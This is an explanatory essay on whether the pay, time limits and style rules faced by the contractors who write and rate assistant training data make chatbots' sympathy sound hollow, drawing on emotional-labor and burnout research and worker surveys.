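# How the working conditions of demonstration writers shape the personas models learn

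## The hypothesis and the ideas it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their developers train them further to answer people helpfully. Part of this training relies on contractors, who write example replies for the model to imitate and judge which of two replies is better. Since the 1980s, sociologists and psychologists have studied other workers whose jobs require them to show particular feelings, such as flight attendants and call-center staff, and how this requirement affects the workers and the service they provide. The hypothesis connecting these subjects is that the conditions under which contractors write and judge sympathetic text affect the sympathy an assistant later offers.

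Imagine a contractor near the end of her shift, writing the assistant's reply to a man whose father died on Tuesday. He hasn't spoken to his brother in years and asks what to say when he phones him with the news. Her style guide requires her to acknowledge the user's feelings first and keep the tone warm, and a timer is running. She writes that she is so sorry for his loss, that grief has no timetable and that he should be gentle with himself. She adds a line about calling his brother when he feels ready, then submits the task.

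The scene is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. In *Behind the Face of AI*, Clara and B (2026) describe their own work in France. They receive real conversations between users and a model and answer the latest message as if they were the model, working at a fast pace under style rules that keep changing. The timer comes from rating work. A Guardian report, reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15.

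A developer will train a model on the contractor's reply and many others. The model should learn from them how a caring person answers someone in grief. The question is whether it also learns how a tired person answers when a rule requires her to sound caring.

### How developers train an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum threads continue. To predict human writing well, the model needs some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story opening in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. A pretrained model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and then writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent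 what Linda and David each wanted and believed.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are replies that people have written in the assistant's role. The reply to the grieving man would be one, and its author is a demonstration writer. Training adjusts the model to assign a high probability to each demonstration, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If x is the prompt and the demonstration consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training raises the sum of log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens. The sum gives every token the same weight, whether the writer chose the phrase with care or typed it because the timer was running.

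Developers then collect preference comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt, y and y′, and records which is better. From many such records the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score r(x, y). The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

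Two replies with equal scores should each win half the time, and a reply that leads by one point should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent. A penalty keeps the model close to the version produced by supervised fine-tuning (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). So the demonstrations still matter after training switches to the raters' scores. Developers have since changed and extended this process, and models now do part of the judging, but the basic sequence is enough to state the hypothesis.

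A persona here means the stable character, with its traits, values and style, that a model's replies express. Marks and colleagues have a more specific theory. They think pretraining gives a model the ability to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, including its sense of humor, preferences, beliefs and goals. They are unsure how completely this explains assistants' behavior. The hypothesis about working conditions needs only the simpler definition, but it does require the character to be stable. A flat reply to one bereaved man is part of the persona only if the assistant is just as flat whenever anyone tells it about a loss.

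### Emotional labor and burnout

The idea that a job can require sympathy, and that this can strain the worker, comes from *The Managed Heart* by the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild (2012), first published in 1983. She sat in on classes at Delta Airlines, where a pilot urged flight attendant trainees to "really smile". She compared their job with that of a seven-year-old boy in a nineteenth-century English wallpaper factory. Whether the boy loved or hated the wallpaper made no difference to the product. A flight attendant's manner, however, is part of what the airline sells, so for her "seeming to 'love the job' becomes part of the job". The attendants Hochschild interviewed often spoke of their smiles as being on them but not of them.

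Hochschild called this emotional labor, and defined it as "the management of feeling to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display", sold for a wage. Demonstration writers have no face or body on view, so applying the term to them extends it to written displays. Here it means managing one's feelings, or their display, because a paid job requires it. This broader use seems fair, since the employer is still buying a show of care. Some data workers use the term themselves, including Asia (2025) in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, though his job was live chat. A passenger reacts to the attendant, but the users whose messages Clara and B answer do not know that a contractor has read them. Whatever strain the work causes therefore cannot come from an ungrateful or hostile customer answering back.

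A display rule is an employer's rule about which emotions a worker must show or hide. "Acknowledge the user's feelings first" is a display rule if the acknowledgment has to sound sympathetic. Display rules don't always demand warmth. The bill collectors Hochschild studied had to be "nastier than natural", while flight attendants had to be "nicer than natural". A worker who doesn't naturally feel the required emotion can meet the rule in two ways. The psychologist Alicia Grandey, whose research is the subject of the Association for Psychological Science's *What 'Service With a Smile' Means for Employee Well-Being*, likens these workers to actors in a very long play.

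Surface acting means changing the emotion one shows but not the one felt. Hochschild's example is a stage actor, disparaged by the director Stanislavski, who delivered his lines very clearly while checking from the corner of his eye whether they were working on the audience. Surface actors, she writes, deceive others about their feelings but not themselves. In deep acting, a person tries to feel the emotion the situation asks for, so that the display follows from it. One of Hochschild's students heard that a close friend had suffered a mental breakdown and noticed that he was less upset than he thought he should be, so he tried to focus on his friend's state and began to picture him in the hospital.

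The contractor could do either. She could type the condolences while thinking about the time, or she could stop and picture a man holding a phone, trying to work out how to start a conversation with a brother he no longer knows. She might also feel sorry for him without trying to, in which case she doesn't need to act.

Both kinds of acting describe what someone does in the moment. Burnout builds up over a longer time. Maslach and Leiter (2016), in *Understanding the burnout experience*, define it as a prolonged response to chronic interpersonal stressors on the job, and give it three parts:

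- exhaustion, which earlier descriptions also called depletion or wearing out;
- cynicism and detachment from the job, originally called depersonalization because the first studies dealt with human services, where it showed as negative or inappropriate attitudes toward clients;
- a sense of ineffectiveness, of accomplishing little.

Bianchi and Schonfeld (2023) point out in *Examining the evidence base for burnout* that the World Health Organization's current definition names nearly the same three symptoms. Burnout is a lasting condition, so one bad evening of timed work does not amount to it. The standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, has a general version for other occupations that measures detachment from the work instead of detachment from clients. A contractor who writes demonstrations and never meets a client could therefore in principle score high on it. Of the three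 symptoms, detachment seems most likely to show in a letter of condolence, although an exhausted writer may also just write less.

### Hollow warmth as a property of text

Hollow warmth can be defined by the words alone, as caring language that doesn't fit what the person said or needs, such as stock sympathy that ignores the details. People who complain that an assistant's sympathy "sounds hollow" often mean that no one is there to feel it. Whether a model feels anything is a separate and much harder question, and the hypothesis does not depend on the answer.

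The man told the contractor that his father had died, that he was estranged from his brother, and that he did not know how to open a phone call, and he asked for words. The contractor's reply qualifies because it contains three sympathetic phrases that would suit any bereavement and no words for the call. A crude test is to paste a reply under a different mourner's message and see whether anything in it has to change. Almost nothing in this one would. A reply that suggested an opening sentence for the call and allowed for the years of silence would fit almost no other message, and it could work with less caring language.

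Measuring this requires at least the amount of caring language and its fit, and the amount is easier to count. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a set of such counts. One is the number of unconditional validation phrases (affirmations of the user's feelings with no "if" or "but" close by) per 100 tokens. Another is how far into the reply the first validation comes. A third compares the number of sentences that validate, V, with the number that redirect the user toward resources or problem solving, R, as (V + 1)/(R + 1). They treat all of these as observable properties of a response, not as evidence of an inner state. They also offer a partial measure of fit, which is the similarity between the emotion words in the user's message and those in the reply. This could catch a cheerful answer to a despairing message, but a reply could still score well by echoing the man's sadness without mentioning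 his brother.

Human judges can assess fit more directly. In *EmoStance* (2026), a project on generating empathetic replies, annotators saw a dialogue and two anonymous responses and chose between them on one question at a time. The questions included how specific the response was to the context and whether the speaker would have "felt responded to". *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) labels replies phrase by phrase with ten empathy tactics. Such labels can reveal when replies make the same moves in the same order regardless of the message.

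Defined this way, hollow warmth is something a reader can find in the text, regardless of what anyone felt. An experienced writer who feels nothing may produce a precise and useful reply, and a deeply moved one may use clichés. The hypothesis therefore depends on a factual question, which is whether surface acting, something a worker does, tends to produce hollow warmth.

### Four links and two routes

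The hypothesis breaks into four claims, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Working conditions alter the worker's state. Time pressure, display rules and long exposure to other people's distress leave some writers and raters exhausted, detached or reduced to surface acting.
2. The altered state changes what the worker produces, either the text of demonstrations or the choices in preference comparisons.
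3. Training picks up the change, so that the model's own replies shift in the same direction.
4. The shift survives whatever further training and filtering the developer applies, and is present in the model that the public uses.

The full chain is a hypothesis. Evidence for one link does not support the next, and a chain of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. As an illustration, if each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%.

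The third link also requires the change to be common enough, and similar enough from worker to worker, that the model learns it as part of how an assistant talks. One worn-out writer among thousands would hardly affect a model. Shared conditions could make the change similar across workers, because people under the same style guide and the same timer may well take the same shortcuts.

The chain can run by two routes, writing and rating. The Indian newspaper DT Next describes both kinds of work in a report on people who train chatbots. In the writing route, the contractor's stock condolences become a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce condolences of that kind. In the rating route, models write the replies, and the worker's state matters only through which of two replies she prefers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define rater state as the rater's current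 internal condition, including affect, attention and self-regulation, as distinct from lasting traits such as background or beliefs. They propose that sustained strain could shift preferences in a consistent direction, and that the reward model could learn the shift. They present this as an untested hypothesis and make no claim about how any particular model was trained.

The two routes could produce different kinds of assistant. A detached writer would probably pay too little attention and so produce the generic sympathy of the opening case. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favor more intense replies, with immediate acknowledgment, unconditional validation and long emotional contact before any turn to practical help. Such a reply might follow the man's story closely, but it would still be hollow in the sense defined above if it kept affirming his grief and never got to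 the phone call. A count of sympathetic phrases could therefore move in opposite directions under the two routes. A third possibility, perhaps the most ordinary, is that a rushed rater simply rewards whichever reply sounds kind at a glance.

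## Who writes and rates the training data, and under what conditions

The paid human work behind chatbots includes more than writing replies and choosing between them. Some workers label violent or sexual text so that software can learn to filter it out. Others chat live with paying customers under invented names. The hypothesis requires separating these jobs from demonstration writing and rating, though reports on "AI workers" often group them all together. Demonstration writers and raters produce the words and choices that shape an assistant's persona, but the most serious distress on record comes from labeling and live chat.

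### Writing as if one were the model

Clara and B, the two workers in France who answer in the model's place, get their tasks through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Their client is a large social media company, which uses each reply as an example of what a qualified person would write. Both workers graduated from prestigious French universities but could not find suitable work elsewhere. They had spent almost a year on Outlier when they told their story in a short comic.

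Outlier advertised $25 an hour and a chance for educated bilingual people to see their skills valued. The tasks call for research, creative writing, proofreading and formatting, at a pace the two call impossible. Outlier recruited them for their personal, human style, but its shifting style rules "censor and standardize" that style. A writer who meets the standard may be accused of cheating, often of having had an AI draft the reply, because her writing is "too good for a human being".

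So a demonstration has to be consistent enough to satisfy the style guide and still pass as human. A nervous writer could manage both by including each element the guide asks for, in order, and attempting nothing ambitious in between. That would produce roughly the reply the grieving man got in the opening scene. This is a guess about how writers would respond, but the two requirements do give them a reason to write this way.

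Clara and B write that the job drained them and damaged their mental health and self-esteem. They ask for a slower pace and mental health check-ins. In their introduction to the comic, they blame the pace, the rules, the suspicion and the lack of any recognition, and do not mention having to feign sympathy. Their testimony comes from two people, but it is good evidence that demonstration writing can wear people out. It is much weaker evidence of emotional labor in Hochschild's sense.

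For this kind of work, $25 an hour is not low, and specialists can get more. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, found Outlier listing work for experts in biology, Malay and Spanish-language coding at $30 to $50. But workers don't always earn the hourly rate for all their time. A former Outlier worker quoted in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* described projects on which tasks expired after a set time, such as an hour, and anyone who ran over lost the pay for the task. Under such a limit, a worker would be paid for a mediocre reply submitted on time but not for a better one finished late.

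### Rating against the clock

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also has figures on pay and pace. TechEquity, an advocacy group, published it with the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, the companies that supply this labor to developers. Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize employed the most respondents.

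The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these by 52 weeks to get annual earnings of $22,620, which assumes steady work all year. The median wage was $14.60 for part-time employees, the largest group, and about $21 for full-time employees and independent contractors. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours earns about $11.76 an hour.

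Time limits matter more than wages for the quality of ratings. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally for this reason, and a third did so every week. A Telus worker described getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that might run for three hours. The worker could take ten minutes but would get paid for five. A contractor working on Google projects said that a manager told a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

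Clear instructions might have made up for some of the lost time, but few respondents had them. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and only 15% thought their training highly effective. The report's headline figure, that 87% regularly received tasks without adequate training, sounds worse than it is because it includes people to whom this happened about once a month. Some of the percentages are also inconsistent. The report puts independent contractors at 23% of respondents in one place and 19% in another, and describes the 31% who had been suspended as "nearly a quarter". These errors don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single percentage.

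A rater who is short of time probably skips whatever takes longest to check. One response evaluator in Arkansas caught a model falsely saying that ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. Noticing this error takes knowledge or a search. A rater who lacks the knowledge and has no time to search may choose whichever reply sounds kind, even if she is not burned out.

Several of the interviewees rated replies for Google through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, or through the staffing firms below it. One had learned to judge a model's replies for accuracy, tone, grammar and relevance, and enjoyed the work until her tasks changed without warning. She now gets different tasks each day, mostly unrelated to what she had learned. Another wrote of feeling "treated like a robot". A third checked facts all day at five minutes a task and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

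Raters of Google's chatbot were already working to short deadlines by 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports Bloomberg's finding that raters of Bard, as Gemini was then called, sometimes had as little as three minutes to apply complicated instructions to an answer. A year later, half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers told The Christian Science Monitor about disheartening treatment there. In 2025, the Guardian reported a cut in one rater's time, which fits the same pattern, although the tasks may have differed too much to compare the times.

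By 2025 the raters had begun to organize. In April, GlobalLogic employees published a letter demanding better pay and job security (The Nation, 2025). GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google does not publish the size of this workforce. The Nation's estimate of as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors comes from a woman who had been working with the raters.

Time pressure also changed how raters were expected to work. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic "super rater" and union member, said in an August 2025 interview that supervisors told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini and move on, instead of researching it themselves. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite his account alongside an earlier change in Google's rules. Google had encouraged raters to pass on specialized replies they weren't competent to judge, but from late 2024 it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood,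 and the only part of a medical reply that every rater understands is its tone.

### Labeling harmful text

The best-known report on conditions in this industry, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), is about workers who labeled text rather than writing or rating it. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, for a project that began in November 2021. About three dozen Sama employees in Kenya, split into three teams, labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo, a reporter for TIME, reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers.

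The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some well over 1,000 words long, which leaves two to three and a half minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70 and the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. All four said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counseling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. Sama ended the contracts eight months early.

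However bad these conditions were, they had no obvious way to shape ChatGPT's manner. The labels were used to train a detector of toxic text, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT and used to help clean training data. An exhausted labeler may choose the wrong category, and a filter trained on enough wrong labels might block a harmless message or let a toxic one through. But the labelers didn't write text for the assistant to imitate or choose between its replies.

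The tasks are separate, but the same people may do both. In the union survey, 70% said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused. A contractor at GlobalLogic described queues that included racism, suicide and the sexual abuse of children. The contractor said that there was no debriefing afterward and that workers needed a lead's permission to leave a task. In US lawsuits, people who worked for Scale AI have said they had to talk with a chatbot about how to kill themselves or poison someone. According to Dawn, Scale AI would not discuss the cases with AFP, but said it warns workers in advance, lets them stop at any time, and provides mental health resources and a support line.

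A rater could thus spend the morning on content about suicide and the afternoon choosing between two letters of condolence. If distress from safety work affects an assistant's persona, it seems more likely to do so through these later choices than through the safety labels themselves. Of the workers surveyed, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. One worker did get emails about wellness habits, illustrated with an animated character. "They pretend and they posture and make gestures of caring," the worker said, and compared the result to babble.

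### Live chat under invented names

Live chat comes closest to the flight attendant's job, because a customer is waiting and may notice if the feeling is missing. Asia (2025) describes this work in detail in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*. He trained in Nairobi as an air cargo agent, found no work in aviation, and labeled data at Sama. The pay didn't cover his family's basic needs, so he looked for more work and became a "text chat operator" for New Media Services.

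The job was to hold romantic and sexual conversations with paying customers through profiles the company had made up. He usually ran three to five of them at a time. He might be Jessica, a 24-year-old student in California, and also Joe, a 30-year-old man in Florida. Colleagues on other shifts used the same profiles, so he often joined a conversation that had been going on for days and had to read back through it to find out who he was supposed to be. Sometimes he even had to work out the profile's gender. He could not refuse or skip a conversation.

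New Media Services paid $0.05 per message and set a minimum message length. Applicants had to type at least 40 words a minute, and a dashboard showed a running count of messages sent. To earn two dollars an hour, a worker had to send 40 messages, or one every 90 seconds, while writing as several characters. One worker told strangers he loved them while his wife and children slept three meters away. A non-disclosure agreement kept him from telling his wife about the work, and she believed he was answering technical support tickets.

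The platform sometimes checked that its operators were not bots. During one check, Asia panicked and defended the character he was playing, explaining why he was a "real woman" because he had forgotten that the question was whether he was human. He interviewed seven colleagues for his essay. One said that love was fake, and that his partner had left with their two-year-old son.

He knew all of this first-hand or heard it from people who did, but he only inferred that the messages trained AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or lover. Customers had sometimes asked whether he was real. The platform recorded everything he sent and measured which replies kept people engaged, and conversations passed between operators so smoothly that he suspected another layer of software was involved. When he later read about AI companions, he concluded that the company was "probably" using him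 to train them. He also wondered whether the customers believed they had bought an AI girlfriend, which would mean he had been posing as a chatbot that played a woman. The company never clarified any of this.

The essay's preface states as fact that his work included "impersonating and training AI companions", but the body is more cautious, and in his shorter summary Asia writes only that he "began to suspect" it. His suspicion is reasonable, since such logs would be useful to anyone building a companion. But a business that charges for conversation would record messages, time replies and pass profiles between shifts whether or not it sold the data, so these practices don't show that he was right. If he was, his messages would have trained a romantic companion, which tells us little about why a general assistant sounds the way it does. His account bears mainly on the earlier part of the chain,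 as the clearest case here of a person who had to display feelings to meet a quota and broke down under the strain.

### Professionals

Vendors now also recruit professionals. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of more than $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, investment bankers, coders and journalists who find this work through Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar firms, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. Some have lost corporate jobs, and others have just finished advanced degrees and can't find other work.

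Higher pay addresses some of the complaints in the union survey, but the work is still insecure and can feel pointless. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted biology experts but then, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom had worked for Mercor. One of the three, dismissed for using AI to do the work, said, "I felt no joy in the work or that I was contributing to society". This resembles the sense of accomplishing little that is part of burnout, although one remark can't establish a diagnosis.

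Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies and felt guilty about the work. This person either chose between replies at random, without paying attention, or deliberately picked the worst one. This guilt is unrelated to feigned sympathy and would affect a model differently. Random choices weaken the preference data without biasing it, so they could not make a model's sympathy hollow by themselves. Deliberately bad choices could bias the data, but only if enough raters agreed on which replies were worst.

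The shift toward experts leaves open who writes an assistant's replies to people in distress. Mercor told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgment. A banker's expertise in valuation doesn't help with a reply to a man who has to phone his estranged brother. A hospice nurse or a counselor would know what to write, and might also cope better with a long shift of such messages. It is unclear whether vendors recruit them for this work.

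### Instructions as display rules

Working conditions include the employer's instructions on what to write or reward, and early developers published some of theirs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, found through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, wrote its demonstrations and ranked its outputs. OpenAI told them to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave kindness, respect and consideration toward other people as examples of harmlessness. In borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

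This last instruction takes its standard directly from service work. A labeler who follows it imagines a helpful employee and rewards the reply that employee would give. But kindness as a part of harmlessness requires less of labelers than the style guide in the opening scene does. They can be considerate by answering clearly and not insulting anyone, without having to sound moved.

Anthropic gave its early raters even less guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers talked with a model and at each turn picked the better of two replies. In 2021, Anthropic's researchers had written a prompt, a text placed before the conversation, that described the AI as polite and emotionally aware, among other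 qualities. They then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Anthropic had addressed this display rule to the model, so the raters chose between replies that the rule had already influenced.

More recent instructions explicitly mention warmth. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports on leaked documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several generated replies. According to one guide, an excellent response should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also instruct contractors to train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

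A few documents from two companies can't show a steady move toward scripted warmth, but they do show a difference between writing demonstrations and rating responses. A display rule for a demonstration writer governs her own words, so she may have to act. A rater applying "appropriately warm" judges warmth without having to display it, much like a supervisor who listens in on call center agents and marks their friendliness on a form. Rating can be tedious and exhausting, but it involves little emotional labor, so research on flight attendants applies less directly to raters than to writers.

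The word "appropriately" also matters, because to apply it a rater has to work out what the user needed. A rater who follows the guide carefully would therefore mark down hollow warmth, but one with too little time can easily ignore the word and check only whether the reply is warm. In that case, the instruction and the deadline together lead to hollow warmth that neither would have caused alone. A blunter rule that required an expression of sympathy every time could produce hollow warmth even from rested and contented workers, so instructions are a rival explanation as well as a working condition.

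### Better conditions

Ouyang and colleagues also surveyed the InstructGPT labelers. The 19 who answered said on the whole that they enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and appreciated how the researchers communicated with them, though some found the work repetitive. They were answering the people who paid them, which probably made their answers more favorable. But they could ask the researchers questions, whereas some workers in the union survey never learned why an employer had rejected their work.

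The Aya dataset, a project of Cohere's research lab, moved further from the vendor model. In *Aya Dataset*, Singh, Vargus, Dsouza and colleagues (2024) describe how nearly 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote and edited about 204,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 65 languages. They worked in languages they spoke fluently, and many wanted those languages better represented in AI. Volunteers lose no wages when a reply takes too long, and they can stop when they are tired. The project still had drawbacks for them, since a public leaderboard created some pressure to produce and their work was unpaid.

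If working conditions affect how writers express sympathy, the condolences written by Aya's volunteers should fit their recipients better than those written by timed contractors. But a direct comparison would be hard to interpret, because the volunteers also differed from contractors in their languages, prompts and reasons for taking part.

Even within the vendor system, many workers want to keep their jobs. Respondents to the union survey, particularly those with an illness, a disability or children at home, valued the remote work and flexible hours. One contractor had left an on-site job after catching COVID three times. A Telus worker in Virginia called the pay abysmal but said the job "could be perfect" if the employer fixed some of its problems.

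### How far the testimony and surveys can be generalized

Workers' testimony can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, because people who write a comic or an essay about a job usually have a complaint about it. If two Outlier workers faced changing style rules and suspicion of cheating, at least one project ran that way. Other workers' similar complaints about expiring tasks and unclear standards make it less likely that the two workers' experience was unusual.

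The union survey has more respondents but a similar weakness. Its 160 respondents were not a random sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, at most about eight percentage points, does not apply. The survey reached people who follow worker networks or saw the posts and chose to answer. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* told them that one aim was to support "worker organizations working to build worker power", which would attract people with grievances. The survey also missed workers who had already quit and perhaps some who feared breaking a non-disclosure agreement, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) calls poor conditions "widespread" in American data work in its press release, but the survey supports the more modest claim that such conditions occur at several of the large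 vendors.

Larger samples exist, but they have limits too. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a team under the researcher Ter Hoeven that offered its questionnaire as a paid microtask on European platforms and got more than 5,000 responses. Many respondents were highly educated people at some distance from the ordinary job market, such as migrants and carers, which fits what Clara and B say about themselves. An American study described by UCLA Anderson Review also sought people active on several platforms at once rather than a representative sample. About 60% of its participants did the work alongside something else. They may be under less strain than a rater who needs the job to pay rent, or they may start the work already tired.

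The bigger difficulty for the hypothesis is that the union survey combined search quality raters, content writers, internet safety evaluators and chatbot trainers in the same percentages. A timer that is too short for checking search results may be long enough for judging a letter of condolence. A better test would sample people who write or rate emotional replies, give them a burnout questionnaire, and record how much time they had. The union survey included no burnout scale, so although it shows that many data workers are short of money and time, and that some describe themselves as drained, it does not show how many have become detached from the people whose messages they read.

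## What scripted emotional work does to workers and to the text they write

Service research includes burnout questionnaires from thousands of people whose jobs require them to sound caring, which the union survey lacked. This research helps more with the first link of the hypothesis, from working conditions to the worker's state, than with the second, from state to text, because researchers usually judge service workers' emotional displays by smiles, eye contact and tone of voice. The most useful evidence on writing comes from an emergency department, where doctors' notes became slightly more predictable after several days of work.

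### Acting and exhaustion

For her doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Emotional Labor*, Grandey (1999) sent questionnaires to 600 administrative assistants at a large university. Their job includes answering questions and handling complaints from students, faculty and visitors, in person or by phone. The 168 who replied rated how often they did each thing listed on an average working day. Some items described surface acting, such as "Just pretend to have the emotions I need to display for my job". Others described deep acting, such as trying to actually feel the emotions they had to show. A third group described reacting to customers naturally and easily. Grandey had expected the third group to be the reverse of surface acting, but the answers formed a separate scale, so the same person can apparently fake emotions in one encounter and respond naturally in the next.

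Each assistant also gave a short questionnaire to a coworker who could watch her with customers, and the coworker mailed it back separately. It asked how much the coworker agreed with statements such as that the assistant showed friendliness and warmth to most customers. Grandey could match 132 of the coworker questionnaires to an assistant's own answers. The table gives the main correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

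| | Surface acting | Deep acting | Natural expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional exhaustion | 0.63 | 0.41 | −0.36 |
| Detachment from customers | 0.55 | 0.17 | −0.36 |
| Sense of accomplishment | −0.42 | not significant | 0.47 |
| Service, as the coworker rated it | −0.31 | not significant | 0.24 |

When Grandey put both kinds of acting into one regression, along with age, sex and features of the job, only surface acting still predicted exhaustion. Deep acting looks harmful in the first row, but people who did a lot of one kind of acting tended to do a lot of the other. In the same kind of analysis, assistants who did more deep acting got somewhat better service ratings from their coworkers, and those who did more surface acting got worse ones. The two kinds of acting together accounted for 11% of the variation in these ratings, so most of it had other sources. Grandey's later article,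 *When "the show must go on"* (2003), reports the same pattern in coworkers' ratings of positive emotional expression, and only surface acting was associated with stress.

Support from coworkers may also matter. Surface acting and service ratings correlated at −0.48 among assistants who reported little support, and close to zero among those who reported plenty. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. But a contractor who works alone at home under a non-disclosure agreement has few people to complain to after a bad task, and would resemble the assistants with little support.

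One of Grandey's results fits the hypothesis poorly. Assistants who felt that their employer expected certain displays did slightly more deep acting, but no more surface acting. A later review of the field, *Emotional Labor at a Crossroads* (Grandey and Gabriel, 2015), similarly concludes that rules about showing positive emotion are mainly associated with deep acting, and rules about hiding negative emotion with surface acting. The rule in the opening scene tells the contractor to show sympathy. She doesn't have to hide anything, since the man will never see her face. So the rule might lead her to try to feel for him, although sympathy for the bereaved differs from the cheerfulness that most service jobs require.

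Hülsheger and Schewe's *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011) pooled 494 correlations from 95 studies, which had 23,574 participants according to the Association for Psychological Science. Surface acting and the mismatch between felt emotions and display rules both correlated substantially with signs of impaired well-being, including burnout and physical symptoms of stress, at between 0.39 and 0.48. Their correlations with performance were much weaker, between −0.20 and −0.05. Deep acting was only weakly related to well-being, but it correlated at 0.18 with emotional performance and 0.37 with customer satisfaction. Humphrey's *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 175 studies, also concludes that emotional labor can harm or benefit employees depending on which kind of acting they use.

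Surface acting shares between 15% and 23% of its variation (the squared correlation) with poor well-being, but at most 4% with performance. Workers who fake their emotions are clearly worse off, yet their work is nearly as good as anyone else's. If the same holds for contractors, many of them could be worn out while their replies changed very little, which would make the first link of the hypothesis strong and the second weak.

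Rest seems to affect how well workers perform emotion. Grandey and Gabriel cite research in which employees who used their breaks to recover gave better emotional performances afterward than those who spent them on chores. For demonstration writers, an unpaid hour spent refreshing a task queue would probably count as a chore.

### Which way the causes run

In most of these studies, the same person reports both how much she acts and how tired she is. Someone answering after a terrible week may give gloomy answers to both. The wording makes this worse because, as Grandey and Gabriel point out, questions about surface acting often mix faking with stress or bad feeling, while questions about deep acting mix it with motivation. Part of each correlation may therefore come from the questions themselves.

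Ratings by other people avoid this problem but have others. The assistants in Grandey's study chose which coworker would rate them, and the ratings were high overall. Observers' expectations can also affect their ratings. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which Black grocery clerks had to make more positive facial expressions than their white coworkers to be rated equally warm.

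It is also unclear whether faking emotions tires workers or tired workers fake because they have no energy left for anything else. *Surface Acting Loss Spirals* (2025) questioned full-time service workers repeatedly to test whether faking and tiredness make each other worse. One of its two studies supported such a spiral, and the other partly supported it. In both, relaxing or doing something else undemanding after work slowed the spiral.

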